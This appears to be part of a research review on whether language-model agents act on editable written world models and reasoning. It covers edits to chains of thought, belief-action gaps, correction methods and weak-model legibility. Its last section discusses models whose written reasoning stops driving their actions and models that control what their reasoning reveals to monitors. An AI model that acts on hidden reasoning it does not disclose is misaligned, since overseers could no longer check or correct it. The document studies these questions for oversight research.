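In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents that could reason in a setting similar to the corridor. The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to archive the unlocked logs and must never touch a locked file. Three times per episode, a background job switches one file's lock and announces which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history.

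Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location in place of its own reasoning, but the table did not produce the same benefit. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments described earlier, models also failed when given a perfect description of the pegs. A reviewer who supplies a correct state therefore can't assume that the agent will draw the right conclusion from it.

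Old notes influenced the agent's actions, sometimes for the worse, because it failed to account for later changes. The researchers picked 75 moments when an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced a switch that locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when the notes were in its prompt and in 10 when they were removed. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still made the mistake 21 times. Numbering the announcements, so that the model could tell a new switch from an earlier one, roughly halved these errors.

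Two other interventions come closest to changing "door: locked" to "door: open". When the agent received reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different state, it acted on that reasoning even when it contradicted the agent's own history. But when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the word "locked" to "unlocked" in a finished piece of reasoning, the model's answers about the lock shifted but its command stayed the same.

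A likely explanation is that the edit left later sentences that still assumed the old fact. In the corridor, a leftover "so I should go left" could be enough to make the agent go left. If this is the cause, a reviewer should correct the fact before the agent reasons from it, or delete the reasoning based on the old fact and have the agent reason again.

### The belief-action gap

An agent can make a wrong move because it is mistaken about the state, wants the wrong outcome, or fails to act on what it believes and wants. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, whose internal maps Arghal and colleagues had decoded. The two teams share members. The agent moved through a 9 by 9 grid containing a key and a locked door, and it could see the whole grid at every step.

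The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's belief state. They estimated how much it valued each state by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that best explain the moves an agent chose. Let Q(s, a) be the value of where action a leads from state s, and let E be the average over the belief state. The average loss from taking action a, compared with the best action in each possible state, splits exactly into two parts:

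total loss = R + I

R = max E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max Q(s, b)] − max E[Q(s, b)]

Each max picks the best action b. R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the action that looks best given its beliefs. I is the value the agent would gain from learning the true state before choosing.

The uncertain corridor door shows the difference, with losses measured in extra moves. If the door is open with probability 0.3, trying it first takes 5.5 moves on average and fetching the key first takes 6. An agent that could learn beforehand whether the door is open would need two moves if it is and six if it isn't, an average of 4.8. For an agent that goes left to fetch the key, R is therefore 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 and I is 5.5 − 4.8 = 0.7. The agent loses the 0.5 by failing to act on the belief it already has, while a better camera could eliminate the 0.7.

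Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning. But the value of I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the belief state the probes recovered after the reasoning was less precise.

These numbers depend heavily on the estimated values, which were poor. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of R is probably estimation error rather than a failure by the agent. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in R may come from a better fit.

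Asking the agent about the grid gave more direct evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. The researchers selected these cases because they were failures, and they asked the questions in a separate run of the model, which might have retrieved facts that the original decision did not use.

A larger sample gave a similar result. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask the agent which move it preferred and what it thought the current state was. On 161 occasions, the preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one. In 66 of these, all six of the agent's answers about the current state stayed correct, so a reviewer checking them would have found nothing to correct.

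### Editing the agent's text and its activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's choice. In one experiment, they added a sentence to the unfinished reasoning stating that a second look at the grid showed another move was correct. In the other, they edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning.

| Intervention | Choice changed to the intended move |
| --- | --- |
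| Added sentence, eventual move below 70% probability | 100% |
| Added sentence, 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| Added sentence, 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| Added sentence, 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Activations pushed towards a chosen move | 3.6% |
| Activations pushed in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Some components replaced with those from another decision | 0% |
| All activations for the 12 tokens replaced | 20.8% |

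The percentages in the first four rows are the probabilities the agent gave, before the edit, to the move it eventually made. Adding a neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered.

But the sentence told the agent which way to go and didn't correct any fact about the grid. An agent might follow "the correct move is right" without using its beliefs about the door, whereas "the door is open" helps only if the agent works out what follows. The high success rates therefore show that people can redirect this agent by writing in its reasoning, but not that its decisions follow a corrected world state.

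The weak result for activations has a similar limit. The researchers chose where to edit because the activations there predicted how decided the agent was, which is different from what it had decided or whether it believed the door was locked. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had more success by targeting beliefs. When its researchers amplified the representation of a belief that the model had not settled on, the model's decision moved in the intended direction significantly more than half the time. Activation edits can thus steer decisions, but being able to read something from activations is a poor guide to whether editing them will work.

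The timing of an edit may also matter. In the grid, the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that several families of reasoning models reach a stable answer well before they stop writing, often in a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. A reviewer who edits one of those later steps may be changing text that no longer affects the decision.

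### Edits that a model ignores, corrects or follows

Unlike these experiments, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) let the agent, which was based on GPT-4o, rewrite everything that followed from an altered step. A second model contradicted the first step of the agent's reasoning, and the agent then regenerated all the later steps and the answer. This removes the problem of leftover conclusions, such as an old "so I should go left" remaining in the text.

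The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics problems. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave its original answer. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre. But the paper also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to the right answer. An agent that rejects a false statement has still used the text, and in a case like this we would want it to reject the statement. The paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited traces in another, so it is unclear how many cases the percentages are based on.

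Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated the possibilities that an unchanged answer can hide. They altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the results over 21,238 continuations were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
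| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the reliable one. Two people labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error. A language model did most of the labelling, and how it split the other cases between "ignored" and "corrected" depended on its instructions. Rewording them changed the share labelled "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

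The model followed edits more often on harder tasks, even when the edits were of the same kind. Changed numbers misled it in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Khanzadeh found that edits had the most effect in mathematics, while Jia and Mu found that they had the least effect in school mathematics. The subject probably matters less than whether the model can reach the answer another way, as with the program traces that strong models could ignore.

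That is fairly good news for correcting agents on long tasks, where the answer is seldom obvious from the prompt. But Jia and Mu inserted only errors, and true corrections might work less often, given the asymmetry that Somov and colleagues found. Jia and Mu's probes could also predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error, but pushing the activations along a single probe direction failed to change which of these it did, over 11,556 attempts.

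### A network that must use the edited belief

A designer might prevent a model from bypassing an edited record by building a network that has to use it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network close to this. It observes simulated pedestrians and predicts which of 24 places each one is heading for. It first estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places the pedestrian believes are open. The final stage receives only those estimates and a summary of the path so far. The network predicts others' decisions rather than making its own, but the simulator supplies the true beliefs and preferences, which are rarely available for language models.

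Halfway along each path, the researchers changed the belief about the pedestrian's destination from open to closed. The predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, pedestrians never choose a place they believe is closed, so the probability would have dropped to zero if the edit had taken full effect. Editing preferences worked much better. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with ones that favored another type of place raised the predicted probability of that type by about 13 to 34 points, depending on how the researchers constructed the new preferences.

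The belief edit always reached the final stage, but the final stage gave it little weight. Training did little to make the network rely on beliefs, because pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 places were closed and their paths often revealed their destinations anyway. A version of the network without any beliefs predicted destinations almost as well. The network was also poor at estimating which places a pedestrian believed were closed, with an F1 score of 33%. Making an edited entry an input to the decision therefore doesn't ensure that the edit will have much effect. In a code world model, by contrast, an explicit rule determines what a locked door does, and the planner applies that rule regardless of the training data.

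Doering and colleagues also checked whether the new prediction was correct. They put the simulated pedestrian into the edited mental state and let the simulator choose a new destination. The network's first choice matched that destination in 6% to 22% of cases, and its top five choices included it in 33% to 47%. Both results were better than chance, but a decision can evidently change in the way an edit implies and still be wrong. For example, an agent in the corridor could respond to "door: open" by correctly abandoning the key but then going to the wrong place, cell 2.

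### What is known about frontier models

The closest test on well-known commercial models removes text instead of editing facts. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On school mathematics, the answer changed 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6's answer changed less than 2% of the time.

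Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning in the lowest-scoring cases decorative, but scores can also be low when the model does use its reasoning, because reasoning often contains the same information more than once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely has a meaningful effect, even when the step is important, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. If a record contains both "door: locked" and "plan: fetch key to unlock door", deleting the first entry may change nothing even if the agent reads every line.

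Reading the text doesn't show which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by how much it raises the probability of the model's final answer. It describes two passages of self-checking that look equally important to a reader but differ greatly by this measure. A reviewer could easily correct the passage that doesn't influence the answer.

No study appears to have edited a stated fact in the reasoning of the strongest models of late 2026 and recorded what they did next. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces to those models don't let outsiders insert edited reasoning. They instead tested whether four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, notice such edits. The models did no better than chance without a warning and usually only slightly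 better with one. On two of the three benchmarks, even warned models mostly failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning was gone. Suspicion of tampering is therefore unlikely to explain how these models respond to edits, though stronger models might be better at noticing them.

The obstacle applies only to private reasoning. An agent can keep its written state in an ordinary file that it reads before each action and that anyone running the agent can edit. A developer could therefore run the corridor test on a frontier agent today by changing one entry and comparing the agent's next action with the one it takes when the file is unedited. Half of the runs should leave out the original observation, so that the record is the agent's only source for the fact. This would distinguish an agent that ignores its record from one that sensibly relies on what it observed.

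## Training agents to act on their stated world model and accept corrections

Editing a model's record often doesn't change its decisions. A developer who wants edits to affect decisions has two main options. The first is to hide everything except the record from the model. The corridor agent would read "door: locked" without seeing the door, so it would have to choose its move from the record alone. The second is to leave the door in view and, during training, reward the agent when its move changes with the record.

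Both options have drawbacks when the record is incomplete. An agent that sees only its record can't recover a fact missing from it. An agent trained to follow its record may disregard its own observations, including any that contain the missing fact.

### Hiding everything except the record

*ABBEL* uses the first option. At each step, the model receives the task instructions, its previous written belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief. A separate call then chooses an action using only the instructions and the new belief. If a reviewer edits the belief between the two calls, the second call receives only the edited version.

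This restriction lowered success rates by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in tasks that ranged from Wordle to diagnosing a customer's faulty device. The researchers read the beliefs and found two main kinds of error. The model sometimes reasoned badly about a new observation, for instance by assuming that a secret code could not repeat a character, and sometimes wrote down events that had never happened. Both kinds of error carried over into later beliefs because the model no longer had the history that would have exposed them.

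In a training method called belief grading, the model writes several beliefs for the same step and earns more reward for those from which past information is easier to reconstruct. On a collaborative coding task, this cut the performance gap to a model with the full history from 21% to 8%. In a number-guessing game, a grader designed for that game closed the gap completely. Rewarding beliefs for preserving past information might also retain facts that a purely predictive reward would drop, such as that the security camera in the corridor was switched off.

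Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, applied a similar restriction to the chain of thought. A model reads a question and writes its reasoning, and then has to answer with the question removed. Its reward is

reward = ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | baseline reasoning)

where p₀ and the baseline reasoning come from the untrained model. The reward is therefore high when the new reasoning makes the correct answer much more likely than the untrained model's reasoning did. The researchers compared this with similar training in which the model could still see the question when it answered. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

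| Benchmark | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP, simpler word problems | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by less than 4 points on average but by 13 points on MMLU. Damaging the reasoning also hurt these models more than the ones that could see the question, as one would expect, since they had only the reasoning to rely on.

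As in Wang and colleagues' system, the restriction doesn't by itself prevent a private code. Viteri and colleagues checked for one by giving the reasoning to other models. The reasoning helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a 2019 model that could hardly have decoded a hidden message. They credit this partly to penalizing drift from the original model's language, which Wang's team mostly didn't do.

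Later work suggests that larger models adapt to the restriction fairly easily. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains models to reason in chunks of fixed size. Near the end of each chunk, the model writes a short state, then continues from that state after a reset. This method matched or surpassed ordinary training on long reasoning, and models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters recovered most of their usual performance in this format without extra training. However, the method was meant to save computation, and people may still misread what the model writes.

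### Two early systems for correcting an agent

Researchers had already combined a restriction of this kind with corrections in 2021, in a paper for the NeurIPS conference. Stein, in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, built a simulated robot that looks for a goal somewhere in an unfamiliar building. Every boundary between explored and unexplored space is an option. A neural network looks at a camera image and estimates three numbers for each option: the probability P that it leads to the goal, the remaining cost S if it does, and the cost F of exploring a dead end. A planner then picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

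expected cost = D + P · S + (1 − P) · (F + cost of the best remaining option)

Here D is the distance to the boundary. These numbers are the planner's only information about unexplored space, so a large enough change to them must change the route.

An auditor can ask why the robot did not take a different route. The software adjusts the network's weights until the robot would choose that route, then reports how the most important numbers changed. For example, it might report that the robot would have gone left if it had rated the left corridor as more likely to reach the goal. If the auditor accepts the explanation, the robot uses the adjusted network for the rest of the trip. Because the options share one network, the correction also changes estimates that the auditor never saw.

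Stein trained the network by the same procedure, which is why the paper calls it training by explaining. At each step, an oracle that knew the whole building identified the best option, and training adjusted the four most influential numbers to make the robot more likely to choose it. Over 1,000 trips through simulated university buildings, the robot travelled 42.46 units on average, 9.1% less than the 46.70 travelled by a simple planner that treats unexplored space as empty. Without the explanation step in training, the saving was 5.1%.

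Stein then took the 50 trips on which the trained robot had done worst relative to the simple planner, and made one correction on each. The average distance on these trips fell from 124.24 to 93.77, still more than the simple planner's 85.05. Across all trips, the corrections saved another 3.6%, which gives the paper's total of 12.7%. The two savings are percentages of different distances, and measured against the simple planner throughout, the total is closer to 12.3%. The oracle, not a person, chose when to correct the robot and which route it should prefer, using knowledge that a human auditor would seldom have.

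Stein also warned that the numbers may not mean what their labels suggest. Training for short routes can make the network overstate the probability that a corridor leads to the goal, so that the robot doesn't miss a possible route. A reviewer who replaced such a number with the true probability could worsen the robot's route.

In *Language-Guided World Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted people to be able to correct an agent's world model in words. They thought this would be more efficient than correcting the agent's behaviour. If you tell a household robot's world model that the floor is slippery, every task that relies on the model can take account of it.

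They used a version of Messenger, the grid game in which the agent delivers a message while avoiding an enemy. Three sentences describe the characters, for example that the plane has the message and is fleeing. The researchers trained a network to predict movements and rewards from the text, using about 100,000 recorded games with their descriptions. In the hardest tests, the characters had never appeared together and each had at least one new attribute. Without the text, the network relied on patterns from earlier games, so it mistook a message-carrying whale for an enemy.

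During the plan discussion, the agent could not act in the new game, so it simulated the game in its world model and presented the result as a plan. The supervisor supplied the description of the game and a better action for each state in the plan, and the agent trained on those actions. The table gives the agent's average score when it later played the real game. A perfect game scores 1.5, and most margins of error are around 0.2.

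| World model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Standard Transformer with the description | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' network with the description | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Network given the correct meaning of the description | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

A description in words clearly helped, provided that the network could connect each sentence to the right character. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the supervisor too, using the game's manual for the words and a rule-based program to suggest actions. They supplied the manual once, before the training on plans, and it described the whole game, so nobody spotted and corrected an error in a plan. Unlike the planner in a code world model, this agent needed further training before a change to its world model affected its behaviour.

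### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

More recent methods leave the input in view and train the model to rely more on its text, as Somov and colleagues did with preference training on edited records. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, automated the search for training examples. A model answers a question step by step. Software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact in the same style, such as a sum with different numbers, and the model continues from there. The score for the altered step is

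score = ln p(original answer | original steps) − ln p(original answer | altered steps)

A score of 1 means the alteration made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned the model on continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8, and gave more weight to those with higher scores. They gave the altered step no weight, so the model did not learn to write irrelevant facts. They also appended the correct answer to many examples to protect accuracy.

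On GSM8K, training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.58 to 1.33, meaning that an altered step made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely, up from 1.8 times before training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.58. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy for any model, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, more than the stated margins of error can explain.

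The correct answers in the training data were essential. With no weight on them, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 3.14 on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

LIFT's choice of examples also matters for oversight. Swaroop and colleagues discarded continuations that scored below 0.5, which typically ignored or corrected the altered step. The remaining examples therefore show a model being thrown off by false or irrelevant text. Training on them makes the model's answers depend more on the text, but gives it no practice at noticing errors. An irrelevant fact also has no correct consequence, so the score shows that the answer became less likely, but not whether the model moved to the right alternative. If someone replaced "door: locked" in the corridor example with "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", the agent might become less sure about going left, but that wouldn't show that it would go right after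 reading "door: open".

### Rewarding driving that matches the stated reasoning

Vision-language-action models take camera images, usually with instructions in words, and produce physical movements. Some write out their reasoning first. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (July 2026) examined 200 driving scenes and found that reinforcement learning often improved a car's predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model to make its written reasoning and predicted path agree.

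Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre such as "yield", and then produces a path. A smaller model called Pinocchio acts as a critic and checks five links:

- from the camera image to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

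The main part of the reward is

reward = −(path error) + Σ λ · ln c

where the sum runs over the links, c is the critic's probability that a link is consistent, and λ is a fixed weight. Path error is the average distance from the path that an expert driver took. Because of the logarithm, a single blatant contradiction costs more than several minor doubts.

The researchers trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links were consistent in 27.7% of cases before reinforcement learning, 43.4% after training on path error alone, and 61.4% with the critic. A method that compared the model's reasoning with an expert's reached 57.5%. The critic helped most with the links to the path, while the comparison with an expert did better at grounding descriptions in the image. Path error was about 4% higher with the critic than with training on path error alone. Gemini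 3.1 Pro judged consistency and had also labelled the critic's training data, so the scores partly reflect how well the driving model learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. But in a check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the clear cases for each link.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be fully consistent and still compute its path without using the text. They define a stronger property, in which overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" makes the car turn right, and the camera image gives the model no other way to restore the original path. They considered this impractical to train for directly, so they rewarded consistency instead.

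The researchers came closest to an intervention when they edited the scene instead of the reasoning, adding fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images. The model trained with the critic recognised the hazard and responded consistently with its reasoning in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for each of three other models. In one scene, the model trained only on path error wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. All the tests compared predicted paths with fixed recordings or images, so no model had to respond to the consequences of its own driving.

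### A second model that rewrites the agent's next step

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, published in September 2026, the agent cannot reject corrections. At each turn, the agent proposes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a terminal command. A second model, the editor, predicts how the proposal would affect progress and labels it critical, exploratory or noisy. Exploratory steps reduce uncertainty without directly solving anything. Noisy steps repeat earlier work, pursue something irrelevant or go in the wrong direction. When a step is noisy, the editor replaces both its reasoning and its action. The system then carries out the new action and records the replacement in the agent's history as if the agent had written it.

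The researchers compared several ways of handling a noisy step, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent each time. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs, on web searches (BrowseComp), terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and building software from documentation (Doc2Repo).

| Handling of a noisy step | Search | Terminal | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editor | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
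| Agent tries again | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Agent gets the editor's reasoning as a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Editor replaces the reasoning only | 41.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| Editor replaces the action only | 45.8 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
| Editor replaces both | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Replacing both raised the scores by 6 to 11 points, while hints raised them by at most about 2. A hint works only if the agent accepts it and turns it into a good action, whereas replacement requires neither. The large gain from replacement is therefore evidence that the editor's steps were better than the agent's, but it is little evidence about the agent's willingness to take corrections. The small gain from hints suggests that the agent often didn't use them well.

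The row for replacing only the reasoning is more informative because the agent's unproductive action still went ahead. Any improvement had to come from later steps, when the agent read the corrected reasoning in its history. The gains were 4.1 points in software and 3.7 in terminal tasks, but only 0.9 in search. With 50 software tasks, 89 terminal tasks and no error bars, these differences are only suggestive. Still, few other studies have tested edited text on long tasks with real tools.

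The editor was a model, and no person reviewed its edits during a run. It started from the same network as the agent and was then trained on 52 billion tokens and 120,000 selected examples. A stronger model wrote the replacement steps in those examples, and the researchers kept a step only if it led to progress when they carried it out. When the agent acted as its own editor without this training, its scores fell to 39.3 in search and 30.7 in terminal tasks, lower than with no editor.

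A person could hardly do the editor's job at the same pace. The editor judged 65% of search steps to be noisy, and the unedited agent averaged 56 turns per question, so a human editor would have to rewrite about 36 steps per question. The editor also made mistakes. On a separate benchmark, about one in five of the steps it called noisy had a different reference label. It improved a stronger agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, on searches (from 44.1% to 52.7%) but gave only limited gains elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to the agent being more capable than the editor.

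They also fine-tuned the agent on successful edited runs and then removed the editor. The agent scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than it did after the same training on its own successful runs. It had learned to make some of the corrected moves by itself, which is useful but different from learning to accept new corrections.

In one of the paper's cases, the edit was particularly safe because it would also have shown if the editor was wrong. The agent had started a server but didn't see it in a list of open ports, so it concluded that the server wasn't running. The list covered only IPv4, the older internet protocol, and the server used IPv6. The editor suggested this possibility and replaced the agent's next command with one that read the IPv6 list. The server appeared there, and the agent changed its diagnosis.

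### True corrections, false edits and later evidence

Changing "door: locked" to "door: open" corrects the record and saves the agent four moves if the real door is open, but sends the agent into a locked door if it isn't. In both cases, an agent that follows the edit gets full marks on a test that only checks whether its decision follows the record, or from a reward that depends only on whether its decision changed. LIFT's examples all contain misleading steps, while the examples for *Agent-Editing World Model* contain only replacements that worked. Neither method trains an agent to accept true corrections and reject false ones. To learn that, an agent would need examples of both, with evidence that lets it tell them apart.

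If the agent sees only the record, an edit is guaranteed to matter, but the agent loses this evidence and can't notice that the edit is false until it has acted. In the corridor, an agent built like *ABBEL*'s would read "door: open", move right and stay in cell 3. Its next update would include that observation, so it should restore "door: locked" and fetch the key. The detour wastes one move. *ABBEL* found that models did correct their beliefs when an observation contradicted them, but that the agent sometimes could not make up for the wasted turns. Wordle, for instance, allows only six guesses. On other tasks one wrong step is enough to fail, as when a false "backup: verified" leads an agent to delete the original files. The text-game agent built by Singh and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it also sees the latest observation when it chooses an action, so it may notice the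 conflict before it moves.

Later observations can also undo an accurate correction. Suppose the door is open, but the camera keeps misreading it as locked, and a reviewer fixes the record. At the next update, the camera reports "locked" again, and the model may change the entry back.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a design in which such conflicts have a definite outcome. A separate program keeps the probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, and the language model sees only the result when it chooses an action. In a system like this, a reviewer could enter a correction as a probability. If the reviewer sets "door: open" to 100%, no observation can ever lower it, so if the door is actually closed, the agent will keep walking into it. At 99%, one failed attempt to go through lowers the probability to zero, assuming that an open door never blocks the agent.

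The faulty camera is harder to handle. Suppose the program assumes that the camera is right 80% of the time and that its errors are independent. Each "locked" reading then divides the odds that the door is open by four. The probability falls from 99% to 96% after one reading, 86% after two, 61% after three, 28% after four and 9% after five. That is below the 20% at which trying the door is worthwhile, so the agent turns back for the key and the reviewer's correction has no further effect. But the five readings repeat a single fault, so the program has counted the same evidence five times. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to edit the camera's assumed accuracy as well as the entry for the door. If the reviewer lowers that accuracy to 50%, the camera's readings no longer change the probability, but a failed attempt at the door still lowers it.

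## Whether explicit world models stay readable and competitive as systems grow

The reviewer can easily lower the camera's assumed accuracy because the corridor's record has only a few entries that anyone can understand. On a large software project, the reader might be an engineer who knows the code, a manager who doesn't, or a cheaper AI model that checks every step because no person has the time. An engineer who reads "migration 14 is not idempotent" knows not to run that database change twice, but the entry may mean nothing to the manager. The gap between what agents understand and what their readers understand will probably widen as agents improve.

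### A weaker model as the reader

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weak models can use a strong model's reasoning. They took reasoning that had led a strong model to a correct answer, cut it off partway, and had a weak model continue it. In the corridor example, the weak model might receive only "The door is locked and the key is in cell 1" and have to work out the rest of the plan. If the strong model skips steps, the weak model has more to work out.

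The researchers repeated this with cut-off points throughout the reasoning and averaged the results:

transfer utility = average, over all cut-off points x, of the weak model's accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps

The score is high if the weak model starts to succeed early. The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weak models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers used only problems that all 12 strong models had solved, to keep the comparison fair.

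| Strong model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
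| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models tend to write the least useful reasoning for weaker ones (a rank correlation of −0.39). Their table supports this only weakly. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but Kimi K2 Thinking is among the most accurate models and ranks first for transfer utility. The correlation between the table's first two columns is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. Length made a clearer difference, with weak models getting more help from longer reasoning (a correlation of 0.68), although the ranking stayed broadly similar after an adjustment for length. A human reviewer might prefer shorter reasoning, since Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens per problem and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716.

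The researchers also had weak models judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct, which is closer to an overseer's job. In mathematics, the judges did better on reasoning with higher transfer utility. When a larger model had planted the errors, the judges' F1 scores were 0.90 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. When the errors were the two models' own, the scores were 0.85 and 0.47. The second comparison is less controlled because the two models may have failed on different problems, but overseers mostly face errors that models make themselves.

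On the science questions, the link disappeared after the adjustment for length. The researchers think this is because a small model can recheck a calculation but can't check a scientific fact it never learned. The same limit would apply to a written state. A weak monitor could use the entry about migration 14 to predict what will happen without being able to tell whether the entry is true. The monitor could still check the entry by running the migration twice on a copy of the database.

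The study included no human readers, and it left out the leading commercial models because their interfaces show only summaries of their reasoning. It also tested single questions, whereas an agent on a long task revises its record many times. But the method would be easy to adapt to such agents. A tester could give a weaker model the agent's record of the current state and a proposed action, then measure how often it predicts the next state correctly. If the agent can use the record and the weaker model can't, the record may rely on shorthand or on knowledge that the weaker model lacks.

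### When the network keeps a better account than the one it writes

An agent can stop acting on its written record even if the record stays clear to readers. Suppose a developer trains the corridor agent to write its four entries before every move. At first the network can't keep track of the key internally, so it has to look up "key: carried" in its own text. As it improves, it learns to infer the key's location from earlier observations. It may also learn facts that have no entry, such as that the door sticks in damp weather. It earns more reward by choosing moves from this fuller, unwritten information. The developer still rewards accurate entries, so the network continues to write them, but it no longer uses them to choose its moves.

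This can happen without deception. The experiments with edited program traces may show an early form of it, since the larger Qwen3 models ignored the edits more often.

Recent work on chain of thought suggests that the conditions for this are becoming more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what their written reasoning shows. Models reasoned better without writing when their underlying network predicted text better, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

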